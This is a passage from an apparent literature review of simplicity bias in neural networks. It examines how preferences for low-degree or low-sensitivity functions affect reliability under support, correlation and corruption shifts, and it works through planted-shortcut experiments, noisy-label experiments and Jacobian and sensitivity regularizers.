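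If the correct function is instead x₁, and x₂ is again always 1 in training, the lowest-degree fit is still x₁, which is now right everywhere. A network that learned x₁x₂ would fail when x₂ is not 1. The training examples and labels are identical in both cases, so no training method can get both right without other information about x₂.

In a 2022 paper, Abbe and colleagues studied this kind of shift by keeping one bit at 1 during training and letting it vary at test time. They proved that if the network ignores the frozen bit, its mean squared error is twice the influence of that bit on the correct function. In the example above, the influence of x₂ is 1 if the correct function is x₁x₂ and 0 if it is x₁. Another of their functions outputs x₂x₃ when x₁ is 1 and x₃x₄ when x₁ is −1, so x₂ matters only half the time. Its influence is therefore ½, and ignoring it produces half as much error as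 when the correct function is x₁x₂.

They then tested whether real networks ignore the frozen bit. In their task, three pointer bits select a window of up to three other bits, and the answer is the majority vote within that window. They froze each of the non-pointer bits in turn and averaged the results of 40 runs. For a transformer and a fully connected network, the error was close to the influence of the frozen bit. An architecture called MLP-Mixer had a weaker preference for low-degree functions, but its error was even higher. Evidently, a weaker preference for simple functions isn't enough to make a network reliable under this shift.

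The training data may also lack a combination of bits rather than a value of one bit. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) examines which function a network learns when many fit the training data perfectly. Its candidate is the *min-degree interpolator*, the perfect fit with the least weight at the highest degree. Ties are broken by the least weight at the next-highest degree, and so on down.

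They prove that some simple networks approach this fit. One is the random features model, in which training adjusts only the output weights and the hidden layer keeps its random starting values. In a typical hidden unit, the weight on a product of k bits is proportional to 1/dᵏ, where d is the number of input bits. With 100 input bits, a product of two bits is a hundred times weaker than a single bit, so the network needs much larger output weights to use it. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the fit with the smallest output weights, which is the one with the lowest degrees.

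The proof assumes that the correct function depends on only a few bits, that d is very large, and that the hidden units respond to their inputs in a suitable way. ReLU, a common hidden unit, gives a weaker preference for low degrees. Abbe and colleagues also prove that certain linear networks ignore a frozen bit if their initial parameters are small enough. These networks have a separate constant term, which learns the frozen bit's contribution before the other parameters grow.

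They have no such proof for transformers, so they ran experiments. They trained transformers on 15-bit strings to output the product of two of the bits, x₁x₂, and left out every string in which both were −1. The lowest-degree fit is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is correct for the other three combinations but gives −3 instead of 1 when both bits are −1. Averaged over ten runs, the transformers learned almost exactly this function. Each bit had taken both values in training, so checking the bits one at a time would not have revealed the missing combination.

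Hahn and Rofin argue that their result about sensitive transformers explains this preference, since high-degree functions are sensitive. But Abbe and colleagues found that the preference can weaken with very large learning rates, with other architectures, or when the correct function depends on many bits.

Inputs longer than those in training pose the same problem. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the lowest-degree fit ignores every input that never varies in training. If a fit depended on such an input, replacing the input with its constant value would give another perfect fit of lower degree. A network that learns the lowest-degree fit will therefore fail whenever the correct function depends on positions that stay constant in the short training examples.

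Abbe and colleagues calculated how badly the lowest-degree fit can fail on parity when the training strings contain only a limited number of −1s. For the parity of ten bits, with at most three −1s in each training string, its mean squared error is more than 7,056 (84²), compared with 1 for a network that always outputs 0.

The same preference can make training faster. Abbe and colleagues designed a curriculum that begins with strings containing few −1s and gradually adds strings with more. At each stage the network can fit the data with a low-degree function, which helps it find the relevant bits, and they report that it learns products of many bits more efficiently this way. The curriculum works because later stages supply the inputs missing from earlier ones. If training stopped early, the network would have learned only a low-degree substitute for the correct function.

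A stability regularizer could strengthen the preference for ignoring frozen inputs if its noise changes those inputs. If the noise changes only x₁, x₁ and x₁x₂ are equally stable on the training data, because x₂ is always 1. But the regularizer of Haris and colleagues can replace any token, so some of its noisy copies have x₂ = −1. At the settings they used for parity, the stability of x₁ is 0.525 and that of x₁x₂ is 0.525², or about 0.28. The regularizer therefore rewards the network for ignoring x₂, although no label shows that x₂ is irrelevant. This makes the network more reliable if x₂ is irrelevant and less reliable otherwise.

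Some unseen inputs, however, are almost never produced by adding noise to training data. Suppose 50 of the bits are always 1 in training, and the noise flips each bit independently with 2 percent probability. A noisy copy has one of those 50 bits flipped on average, and the chance that all 50 flip is 0.02⁵⁰, which is effectively zero. The network could therefore give any answers on strings where all 50 bits are −1 without affecting its measured stability. Likewise, random noise on photographs almost never produces a pencil sketch, so high stability on photographs is no evidence of stability on sketches, let alone of accuracy.

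One could measure stability over all possible inputs instead, but a function can be stable everywhere and still be wrong. Identifying the correct function requires other information, such as knowledge of the task. Abbe and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to use such knowledge with a regularizer based on symmetry, which rewards the network for treating certain inputs alike. This can counteract the preference for low degrees if the correct function has that symmetry.

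### Correlation shift

When a shortcut and the right feature both predict the training labels, a preference for simple functions favours whichever is simpler. Suppose the correct label is the majority vote of x₁, x₂ and x₃, and a fourth bit happens to equal the label in every training example. Copying the fourth bit has an average sensitivity of 1, while the majority vote has 1.5, so a penalty on average sensitivity favours the shortcut. Now suppose the correct label is x₁, and the shortcut is the parity of three other bits. The shortcut has an average sensitivity of 3, so the same penalty favours the right feature.

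Shortcuts are rarely perfect, and then the choice also depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work this out by treating learning as a form of compression. One way to send someone a long list of labels is to send a model that predicts them, followed by corrections for whatever the model gets wrong. Leaving out the part that is the same for every model, the message takes

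L(p) + N·D(p) bits

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model p, and N is the number of training examples. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed for corrections because p isn't the best possible predictor. An ideal compressor picks the model with the smallest total number of bits. With few examples, that choice depends mostly on L(p), but D(p) becomes the main factor as N grows.

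Marty and colleagues compare three kinds of model. The first relies on a simple shortcut and the second on the right feature. The third also uses complicated cues to identify the environment an input came from, such as the hospital that took an X-ray, and then uses the correlations that hold there. This third model predicts the training data best but can fail in a new hospital. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the choice of model changes.

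| Model | L(p) | D(p) | Total for N = 1,000 | Total for N = 10,000 | Total for N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.25 | **350** | 2,600 | 25,100 |
| Right feature | 500 | 0.05 | 550 | **1,000** | 5,500 |
| All cues, including the environment | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | **2,500** |

The compressor switches from the shortcut to the right feature once the better predictions save as much length as the longer description adds, at N = (500 − 100)/(0.25 − 0.05) = 2,000 examples. It switches to the environment cues at N = (2,500 − 500)/(0.05 − 0) = 40,000. It uses the right feature between these two points, so more data makes it more reliable under a correlation shift at first, but less reliable once it passes 40,000 examples. Marty and colleagues note that with more varied training environments, the compressor switches away from the shortcut sooner, because the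 shortcut then predicts the labels less well.

In this model, a stronger preference for simplicity postpones both changes. If a regularizer doubled the penalty on every model's description length, the compressor would use the right feature between 4,000 and 80,000 examples. With 3,000 examples, it would still use the shortcut, although an unregularized compressor would already use the right feature. With 60,000, the regularizer would keep it from using the environment cues. The noise stability regularizer's effect might not shrink as much with more data, because it adds a reward for every training example, whereas the penalty on description length applies only once.

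Marty and colleagues tested their theory by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit in a small image was 5 or more. In one set-up, the digit's colour was a shortcut that matched the label in 75 percent of the images. In another, a network could use a watermark to identify the environment, but only by memorizing the many possible watermark patterns. As the training set grew, the networks moved from relying on colour to relying on digit shape in the first set-up, and from digit shape to the watermark in the second. Both changes were more gradual than the theory predicts. Across variations of the two set-ups, the predicted and observed points of change had a correlation of 0.976.

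That is a close match, but the predictions relied on measurements from the same kind of network. To estimate how many bits a model takes to describe, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and measured how much data they needed to learn it. The result supports their account of the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, but it doesn't show that average sensitivity or noise stability would predict the same changes. The networks were also small, and the theory assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features, whereas real networks often blend features.

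Under their definition, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples, so the features it learns fastest are simple whether or not they are shortcuts. In the colour set-up, the unreliable feature needed the least data. A method that helps a network learn from fewer examples could therefore just be helping it find the shortcut, so faster learning is not necessarily a sign of reliability.

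Even the prediction that a stability regularizer favours the simpler feature depends on the inputs used to measure stability. Suppose a parcel's sticker colour, service code and postage paid always agree in training, and noise flips each with probability one quarter. On training inputs, a network that reads only the sticker keeps its answer 75 percent of the time, while one that takes a majority vote of all three features keeps its answer 84 percent of the time, because two unchanged features outvote a flipped one. On uniformly random inputs, the single-feature network is more stable, keeping its answer 75 percent of the time compared with 70 percent for the majority vote.

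So when a regularizer measures stability on real training data, it may reward a network for relying on several redundant features, even when using one would be simpler. Such a network would keep sorting parcels correctly after the blue stickers ran out, as long as the service code and the postage stayed reliable. If the postage changed at the same time as the stickers, the two misleading features would outweigh the service code.

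## Experiments with planted shortcuts and noisy training data

Researchers who build a task themselves know the correct rule, so they can check whether a network has learned it or something else that fits the training data about as well. Several groups have used such tasks to study simplicity bias, mostly in ordinary training without an added regularizer. This bias helps transformers find certain rules in very noisy data, but it can also lead networks to a simpler rule that fails once the data change. Two experiments come closer to testing a regularizer. In one, a reward for sensitivity helped transformers escape a wrong rule, while in the other, a penalty on sensitivity did not reduce networks' reliance on a planted shortcut.

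### Training on noisy inputs and testing on clean ones

Peters and colleagues trained networks on noisy data and tested their accuracy on clean data, the reverse of the usual corruption shift. To make the training data, they generated random bit strings, labelled each one with a chosen function, and then flipped each bit with probability p while keeping the original label.

This is difficult because the function that best predicts the labels from noisy strings may not be the function that produced the labels, as in the earlier example of a rule that requires three 1s. The best predictor gives each noisy string its most likely label. Training on noisy strings pushes a network towards this predictor, even if that makes the network less accurate on clean strings.

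For the majority vote of an odd number of bits, as for parity, the best predictor on noisy data is the correct function itself. In three majority tasks, such as the majority of 5 bits out of 40, Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each noise level, with 2,000 examples. At modest noise levels, the median transformer was more accurate than the best LSTM. Parity of 4 bits out of 20 was much harder, and many networks of both kinds failed, but some transformers learned it from noisy strings, while the LSTMs almost never did. LSTMs have a weaker simplicity bias than transformers, so these results fit the idea that the bias helps a network avoid memorizing noise.

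Sparse parity is also one of the tasks on which Haris and colleagues measured a speed-up. But sparse parity is a poor guide to other functions, because for most of them the best predictor under strong noise isn't the correct function.

Peters and colleagues showed this with 3,200 random juntas that depended on 5 to 8 bits. The transformers hardly overfitted, and their accuracy on held-out noisy strings was close to the best possible, but they generally failed on clean strings. Testing them only on data from the same noisy source would not have revealed this failure.

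The transformers did worse on clean strings when the best noisy predictor was much less sensitive than the correct function. It was never more sensitive in any of the 3,200 cases. For a random function of n bits, where n is large, Peters and colleagues prove that the average sensitivity of the best noisy predictor is approximately

(n/π) · arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) )

The random function has an average sensitivity of about n/2. With 10 percent of the bits flipped, the formula gives 0.43n, and with 30 percent it gives 0.24n, about half the sensitivity of the correct function. Noise in the training data therefore tends to make the best predictor simpler than the correct function. Peters and colleagues give an exception, a function whose best predictor under noise is more sensitive than the function itself.

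These results don't establish that simplicity bias causes the failures. When the best noisy predictor is much simpler than the correct function, it also tends to be noticeably more accurate on noisy data, so a network without a simplicity bias could also learn it. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this problem and designed another experiment to address it.

### The trap function

They searched for a function for which the best predictor from noisy inputs is simpler than the function itself but hardly more accurate on noisy data. The function they chose depends on 8 of the 14 input bits and outputs 1 when exactly three or four of those 8 are 1. The noise flips each bit with probability 0.2. If two of the 8 bits are 1 after the flips, an average of 2.8 were 1 before, and there is about a 52 percent chance that three or four were. The best predictor from noisy inputs therefore outputs 1 when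 two, three or four of the 8 noisy bits are 1.

The table compares this task with another they tested, the majority of 4 bits out of 30, where a tie counts as 1. The figures follow from the definitions of the two tasks.

| | Trap function | Majority of four bits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bits flipped | 20% | 32% |
| Correct rule outputs 1 for | three or four 1s | two or more 1s |
| Best noisy predictor outputs 1 for | two, three or four 1s | one or more 1s |
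| Average sensitivity of the correct rule | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Average sensitivity of the best noisy predictor | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy of the correct rule on noisy strings | 62.0% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy of the best noisy predictor on noisy strings | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy of the best noisy predictor on clean strings | 89% | 75% |

On the trap function, the simpler rule gets only about 39 more examples right in every 10,000. The training data hardly favour it, so what a network learns depends heavily on its own biases. The transformers moved towards the simpler rule and failed to learn the correct one. The LSTMs memorized the training data and also failed, so a weaker simplicity bias wasn't enough to solve the task.

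Peters and colleagues then added the term −λI[f] to the transformers' loss, where I[f] is the sensitivity of the function f that the network computes and λ sets the strength of the term. Because training lowers the loss, this term rewards high sensitivity, whereas a simplicity regularizer would penalize it. The paper's abstract describes the term as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula has the opposite sign. With λ = 1, most of the transformers came much closer to the correct rule, and some learned it.

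This worked only for a narrow range of λ. One likely reason is that the reward favours sensitivity in general rather than the correct rule. The parity of the same 8 bits has an average sensitivity of 8, compared with 3.5 for the correct rule, so too strong a reward could push the network towards functions more sensitive than the correct rule. On the four-bit majority, the reward barely helped at any strength tested. In that task, the simpler rule is 2.2 points more accurate on noisy strings, and the ordinary training loss favours it much more clearly.

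The trap experiment is good evidence that a preference for low sensitivity can stop a transformer from learning the correct function, because changing the preference changed the result. It implies that a regularizer like the one from Haris and colleagues could do harm on this task. But Peters and colleagues present it as a demonstration under tightly controlled conditions, which may be rare. For their random juntas, the best noisy predictor was usually the correct function when noise flipped fewer than about 10 percent of the bits. They also note that natural data may not contain that much noise, and that errors affecting several bits together could make the best predictor more sensitive rather than less.

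### Transformers and multilayer perceptrons

Transformers look like a better choice than LSTMs for noisy data, because LSTMs did so badly in these experiments, but the comparison with *multilayer perceptrons*, plain networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer, is more mixed. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons to compute the parity of half the bits in a string, without telling them which half. In the noisy version, some training examples had one relevant bit flipped, which always reverses the parity. The correct rule was still the best predictor, unlike in the trap experiment, but the networks had to find a complicated rule despite the noise.

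When trained on noisy examples, the transformers did better on clean test strings than the perceptrons, which often memorized the noise. With clean training examples, the perceptrons did better on long strings, reliably learning parities on up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. Paren attributes both results to the transformers' stronger simplicity bias, which makes them less likely to memorize noise but also makes complicated rules harder for them to learn.

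Transformers also trained more slowly when the data were more varied. The table gives their accuracy on clean 18-bit strings, first with a fixed budget of 10,000 steps and then with a budget of 1.25 steps per training example.

| Training examples | Training accuracy, fixed budget | Test accuracy, fixed budget | Training accuracy, scaled budget | Test accuracy, scaled budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
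| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

The transformers couldn't fit the training set of 80,000 examples within the fixed budget, but they learned the rule perfectly with ten times as many steps. The two budgets are the same for 8,000 examples, so the difference of about five points in that row is presumably random variation, and only larger gaps in the table are informative.

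A strong simplicity bias evidently doesn't guarantee fast training when the correct function is complicated. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the bias, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptrons at the same width setting. The transformers also had a lower learning rate and used dropout and weight decay, while the perceptrons used neither regularizer. Paren warns against reading the results as a contest between the two architectures.

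One experiment resembles a choice between shortcuts and a reliable feature. Each input contained five short parities that matched the label 60 percent of the time and one longer parity that always matched it. The perceptrons were more accurate when every training example was new than when they trained on a fixed set of 8,000. The transformers were often less accurate with new examples and failed to learn the reliable parity when it was long. This test had no distribution shift, but a network that had learned only the five weak features would lose accuracy if they stopped predicting the label.

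### Planted shortcuts

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues make the best-known case against simplicity bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They built data in which several features each predict the label perfectly but differ in simplicity. They count a feature as simple if a few straight cuts can separate the two classes, which is a different measure from average sensitivity or noise stability.

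Shah and colleagues' main artificial dataset has 50 coordinates. One is simple, with positive numbers for one class and negative numbers for the other, so a single cut separates them. In each of the other 49, the two classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. To find out which coordinates a trained network relies on, they shuffled the values of some coordinates across the test examples, which destroys the connection between those coordinates and the label.

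Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 didn't change it. This was true of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Even with 249 complicated coordinates and one simple one, a network relied only on the simple one. The networks could have learned the complicated coordinates, since they reached 100 percent accuracy when the simple coordinate was missing from the training data.

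Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour with images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, although one, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Networks can even rely on a simple feature when a more accurate one is available. In another dataset, the simple coordinate predicted the label only 95 percent of the time, while every other coordinate predicted it perfectly through seven alternating bands. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate and got about 95 percent of ordinary test examples right, so simplicity bias lowered accuracy by about five percentage points even without distribution shift. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't help.

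In these datasets, the network with the simplest boundary is also easier to disturb. An adversary can change its answer by altering one coordinate, whereas a network that used all 50 would give the wrong answer only if many of them changed. Adversarial training, like a regularizer that rewards stability, favors networks that resist small disturbances. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, it made networks somewhat more robust by getting them to combine several simple features where these were available. The networks still ignored the complicated features, although rewarding stability might have been expected to make networks use them too.

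Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, tested a sensitivity penalty directly. They made collages of four pictures, each from a different dataset: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). In the training collages, all four pictures predicted the label. In each test, one picture still did and the other three were random. The table shows the accuracy of the best network in each group on each test. Guessing would score 50 percent.

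| Training method | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 32 networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Penalty on the Jacobian, 32 networks | 98.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| Penalty on similarity between networks, 96 networks | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Ordinary training with only one predictive picture | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

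A Jacobian penalty of the same kind shortened grokking in the *GrokAlign* experiments, but here the networks trained with it still relied entirely on the digits. A kind of regularizer that can speed up training therefore didn't improve reliability under correlation shift in this case. The result isn't evidence that the penalty makes reliability worse, because ordinary networks already relied on the digits alone.

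### Methods that counteract simplicity bias

The method that did work on the collages trains many small classifiers at once and penalizes each pair for responding to the same features in the same way. Teney and colleagues measure this overlap as the dot product of the two classifiers' gradients with respect to the input, and they add it to the loss. Some of the classifiers then have to learn features other than the digits.

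Someone still has to choose among the classifiers. For each test, Teney and colleagues picked the one with the highest test accuracy, which a developer can't measure before the shift happens. They argue that a developer could choose using a small set of shifted examples or an expert's inspection instead, and that every method needs some information of this kind.

Gains were smaller on more natural images. Networks trained on the BAR dataset learn to recognize activities from photographs in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and are tested on photographs of the same activities elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. With 64 classifiers, the diversity penalty raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 64.4 percent. The best classifier's accuracy rose from 64.9 to 67.1 percent, and a Jacobian penalty raised it almost as much. On PACS, where the test images are in a style absent from training, such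 as sketches, average accuracy rose from 82.0 to 82.9 percent. Teney and colleagues say that their method does not always improve average accuracy.

Networks may also learn complicated features without making much use of them. Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell coloured 1s from coloured 5s, with colour as the shortcut. Of the 32 units in its last hidden layer, 26 closely followed colour and only 4 followed shape. If one feature appears in five units and an equally useful one in a single unit, the classifier with the widest margin gives all six units the same weight, so the repeated feature has five times as much influence.

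Addepalli and colleagues address this with a regularizer that requires that a second mapping reconstruct the hidden units from the network's output scores. If the scores depended only on colour, they would contain too little information to reconstruct the units that respond to shape. The researchers first train the network normally, then retrain only its last layer with this regularizer, and finally freeze that layer and fine-tune the rest.

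They tested this on images that paired ten kinds of digits with ten kinds of photographs. To measure how well a network could classify by the photograph alone, they replaced its digit features with their average. An ordinary network scored 51.9 percent and their method scored 68.1 percent, while accuracy from the digits alone also rose slightly. Their method still fell well short of the 88.5 percent scored by a network trained with uninformative digits from the start.

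The ordinary network's 51.9 percent is far above the 10 percent expected from guessing, so this network depended less on the digits than the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments. This may be partly because it processed the digit and the photograph separately before combining them. Replacing features with an average is also a gentler test than shuffling them, which may explain some of the difference.

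The order of the training steps greatly affected accuracy. When Addepalli and colleagues applied the regularizer to the whole network at once after ordinary training, accuracy from photographs reached only 54.1 percent. They suggest that the network may have made reconstruction easier by learning fewer complicated features, which defeats the regularizer's purpose. A regularizer that rewards low sensitivity could plausibly have a similar problem if dropping a useful feature is the easiest way to reduce sensitivity.

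On DomainBed, a collection of five image benchmarks with training and test data from different domains, the method raised average accuracy from 63.3 to 66.8 percent. Addepalli and colleagues chose their settings using data from the training domains, so this result, unlike the best-classifier results from the collages, didn't require access to the shifted data. Accuracy rose by 8 points on TerraIncognita, which contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations, but by only 0.1 points on VLCS, which combines several photograph collections.

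Some of that improvement may reflect generally better networks rather than greater robustness to shift. *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) found that reducing simplicity bias also raises accuracy on ordinary test data. Its method trains a network briefly, duplicates the examples in each class that the network has been slow to learn, and restarts training on the enlarged set. The paper reports that other methods for reducing simplicity bias also improve ordinary accuracy, though by less.

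Their theory also links shortcuts to speed. They consider images that all contain a weak feature, while only some contain a strong one. The weak feature would be enough to classify every image, but they prove that gradient descent at first learns only the strong one. *Sharpness-aware minimization*, which looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss, learns the two features at more similar rates but takes twice as long to train. In this case, a developer who chose the faster method would get the network that relies more on the feature it learns first.

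Nguyen and colleagues also report benefits under distribution shift, but they focus on ordinary test data. A more direct approach is to change the bias built into the network. Paren cites 2025 work in which Teney and other colleagues design networks to favour complex functions by using special activation functions, which determine how each unit responds to its input.

### How often the shortcut is the simpler feature

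All the planted-shortcut experiments pair a simple feature with a complicated one and then make the simple one unreliable. If Shah and colleagues had reported only the test in which they shuffled the complicated feature, the images of cars and trucks, their networks would have looked perfectly robust. The experiments show that a network can depend entirely on the simplest feature, but whether this does harm depends on which features change in practice.

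Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that unreliable features in real data tend to be simple. Their example is a network that separates swans from bears by colour and so mistakes a polar bear for a swan. Teney and colleagues argue that the problem should grow as tasks become more complicated, because more of the possible patterns are simpler than the correct rule. They add that any such rule of thumb depends on the task. Unreliable features can also be complex. If a hospital's scanner leaves a faint, intricate pattern in its images, a network biased toward simple features may be less likely to use it.

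To measure how common the harmful case is, researchers would need a way to identify the features in real data and rank them by simplicity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies used partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature, and features are easier to define in such data.

Simplicity bias may also do harm without any obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that this bias can widen accuracy gaps between groups, even when the training data are balanced, if one group is harder for the network to learn. This is a different problem from distribution shift.

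The diversity penalty raised the best accuracy on house numbers by almost 35 points on the collages, but it raised average accuracy by only 2.4 points on BAR and 0.9 points on PACS. Either simplicity bias does much less damage on these two benchmarks than on the collages, or the method is worse at finding the right features in natural images, where they are harder to separate.

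## Sensitivity penalties tested on image and text benchmarks

Penalizing sensitivity can make image classifiers more accurate on noisy and blurred images. This is the most direct evidence that a simplicity regularizer can improve reliability, but most of it comes from small images with artificial corruptions. The gains are smaller or less certain when the test images come from a different source or the training data contain a shortcut. Few of the experiments also measured training speed.

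### Measuring sensitivity on images and text

Bits can only flip, but pixels and words can change in many ways, so average sensitivity needs adapting before it can describe a real network. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, divide an image into small square patches, add random noise to one patch, and check whether the network's answer changes. They do this for every patch and average the results over many training images:

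S = (1/T) · Σₜ P(noise in patch t changes the answer)

Here T is the number of patches. Each probability is analogous to an influence, so S corresponds to average sensitivity divided by the number of inputs. The method adds noise instead of swapping in a random patch because a random patch would rarely look like part of a natural photograph.

The table compares their CIFAR-10 results for convolutional networks, which build up an answer from small local patterns, and vision transformers, which process image patches much as a language model processes tokens. All four networks had similar accuracy on the training images. The last column is the sensitivity multiplied by 64, the number of 4 × 4 pixel patches in each image.

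| Network | Type | Sensitivity | Average number of patches where noise changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 0.3673 | 23.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 0.0827 | 5.3 |
| ViT-small | Transformer | 0.0050 | 0.3 |
| ViT-simple | Transformer | 0.0014 | 0.1 |

The difference is much smaller between large pretrained networks. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, a transformer had a sensitivity of 0.0191 and a convolutional network of similar accuracy had one of 0.0342.

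The gap in sensitivity between architectures also depends on the kind of noise. Vasudeva and colleagues found that ResNet-18 was more than 16 times as sensitive as ViT-small to noise in single patches, but only about twice as sensitive to weaker noise spread over the whole image. They prefer the patch measure because it separates the architectures more clearly. But noise over the whole image is closer to the definition of noise stability and to the noise a poor camera adds, so the smaller ratio is probably a better guide to robustness.

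The text experiments add noise to the list of numbers that represents a token. They use two datasets of sentence pairs, and the network has to decide whether the two sentences in a pair mean the same thing. On MRPC, which contains 5,801 pairs, the sensitivity was 0.15 for an LSTM and 0.002 for a RoBERTa transformer. On QQP, a much larger set of questions from the website Quora, it was 0.09 for the LSTM and 0.03 for RoBERTa.

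### Penalizing sensitivity in a vision transformer

Vasudeva and colleagues then tested the image networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. They used 14 kinds, including random noise, blur, fog and contrast changes. The transformers were more accurate than the convolutional networks on almost all of them, even on weather effects that look nothing like the noise used to measure sensitivity.

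This comparison can't show that low sensitivity caused the robustness, because the two types of network differ in many other ways. Vasudeva and colleagues therefore lowered the sensitivity of ViT-small without changing its architecture. In one version, they added noise to a random patch of each image and penalized the squared difference between the network's outputs for the noisy and clean images. In a second version, they added noisy copies of the training images, with the correct labels, to the training set.

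The penalty lowered the sensitivity from 0.0050 to 0.0026, and the noisy copies lowered it to 0.0007. Both versions were more accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary ViT-small, particularly on noise and blur. Because only the training method changed, this is good evidence that a sensitivity penalty can help under corruption shift, and much better evidence than the comparison between architectures.

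The gain on noise is unsurprising, since both methods add noise during training. A plausible explanation for the gain on blur is that random noise hides fine detail, so a network that tolerates noise has to rely less on that detail, which blur also removes. This would also explain why the gains were smaller for weather effects and contrast changes, since fog and low contrast mostly affect large areas of an image together.

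These corruptions were fairly mild, at severity 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. Vasudeva and colleagues don't calculate effective robustness, so it is unclear how much of the gain goes beyond what a generally better network would achieve.

Their theory gives only loose support. They prove that noise changes the answer of a function of bits with a probability of at most

½ · (1 − ρ^(s²))

where ρ is the correlation between each bit and its noisy copy, and s is the largest number of bits that could each change the answer on any single input. For the majority of three bits, s is 2. If noise flips 2 percent of the bits, ρ is 0.96 and the limit is 7.5 percent, while the true chance is 2.9 percent and the earlier bound from average sensitivity gives 3 percent. The limit also depends on the most sensitive input, whereas the experiments measure an average.

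### The Jacobian penalty

Researchers penalized sensitivity long before they linked it to grokking. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, trace the idea back to work by Drucker and LeCun in 1991. Their own penalty uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that also appears in *GrokAlign*. They square every entry, add up the squares, and add the total to the loss:

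loss = prediction loss + (λ/2) · average of Σ (∂zᶜ/∂xᵢ)²

Here zᶜ is the network's score for class c, xᵢ is one input, such as the brightness of a pixel, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers every pair of class and input, and the average covers the training examples in each step.

The penalty should help against noise. If each input changes by a small random amount with variance σ², the squared changes in the scores add up to about σ² times the sum in the penalty. On MNIST, the square root of this sum, called the Jacobian norm, was 32.9 for an ordinary network and 1.1 for one trained with the penalty. Noise with σ = 0.1 would therefore move the scores by roughly 3.3 in the ordinary network and 0.11 in the penalized one. This estimate holds only for small disturbances, because a derivative describes a function only near the point where it is calculated.

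An exact calculation needs one backward pass for each class, which would be a thousand passes for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues instead calculate how strongly the inputs affect the scores along one random direction, which takes one additional backward pass and gives the right answer on average. In their tests, the penalty made training take about 1.3 times as long on MNIST and up to twice as long on CIFAR-10. To save time overall, it would have to reduce the number of training steps by at least 23 percent on MNIST and by up to half on CIFAR-10.

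On MNIST, the penalized network withstood random pixel noise better than networks trained with weight decay or dropout, which switches off random units during training. The penalty also helped against noise on CIFAR-10. But on ImageNet, the largest of the three datasets, it did not visibly improve robustness to random noise. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the network may already have been robust enough without it. The ImageNet result is preliminary, because they used weaker penalties than on the smaller datasets and trained only once for each setting, but it is a reason not to assume that the gains on small images carry over to large ones.

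The penalty helped against adversarial examples on all three datasets. On MNIST it did better than adversarial training, but this was a weak baseline because it trained on images with pixels changed by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, while one of the attacks could change a pixel by up to 0.125. Adversarial examples also differ from natural corruption, such as sensor faults, because an attacker looks for the most damaging change.

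### Sensitivity and ordinary accuracy

Low sensitivity might also correlate with better accuracy on unshifted data. Vasudeva and colleagues and Hoffman and colleagues both cite *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak and colleagues, 2018), which found this correlation. Vasudeva and colleagues say the result is for fully connected networks.

Lowering sensitivity on purpose does not necessarily have the same effect. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hoffman and colleagues, the Jacobian penalty cut a convolutional network's Jacobian norm from 115.1 to 4.0, but accuracy fell from 76.8 to 75.4 percent. Dropout produced the most accurate network, at 80.7 percent, and also the most sensitive, with a norm of 184.2.

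### Shifts between natural datasets

Hoffman and colleagues also tested their MNIST networks on USPS, a separate collection of lower-resolution handwritten digits. This is a natural shift between datasets, since the USPS images aren't corrupted MNIST images, and it is closest to a support shift.

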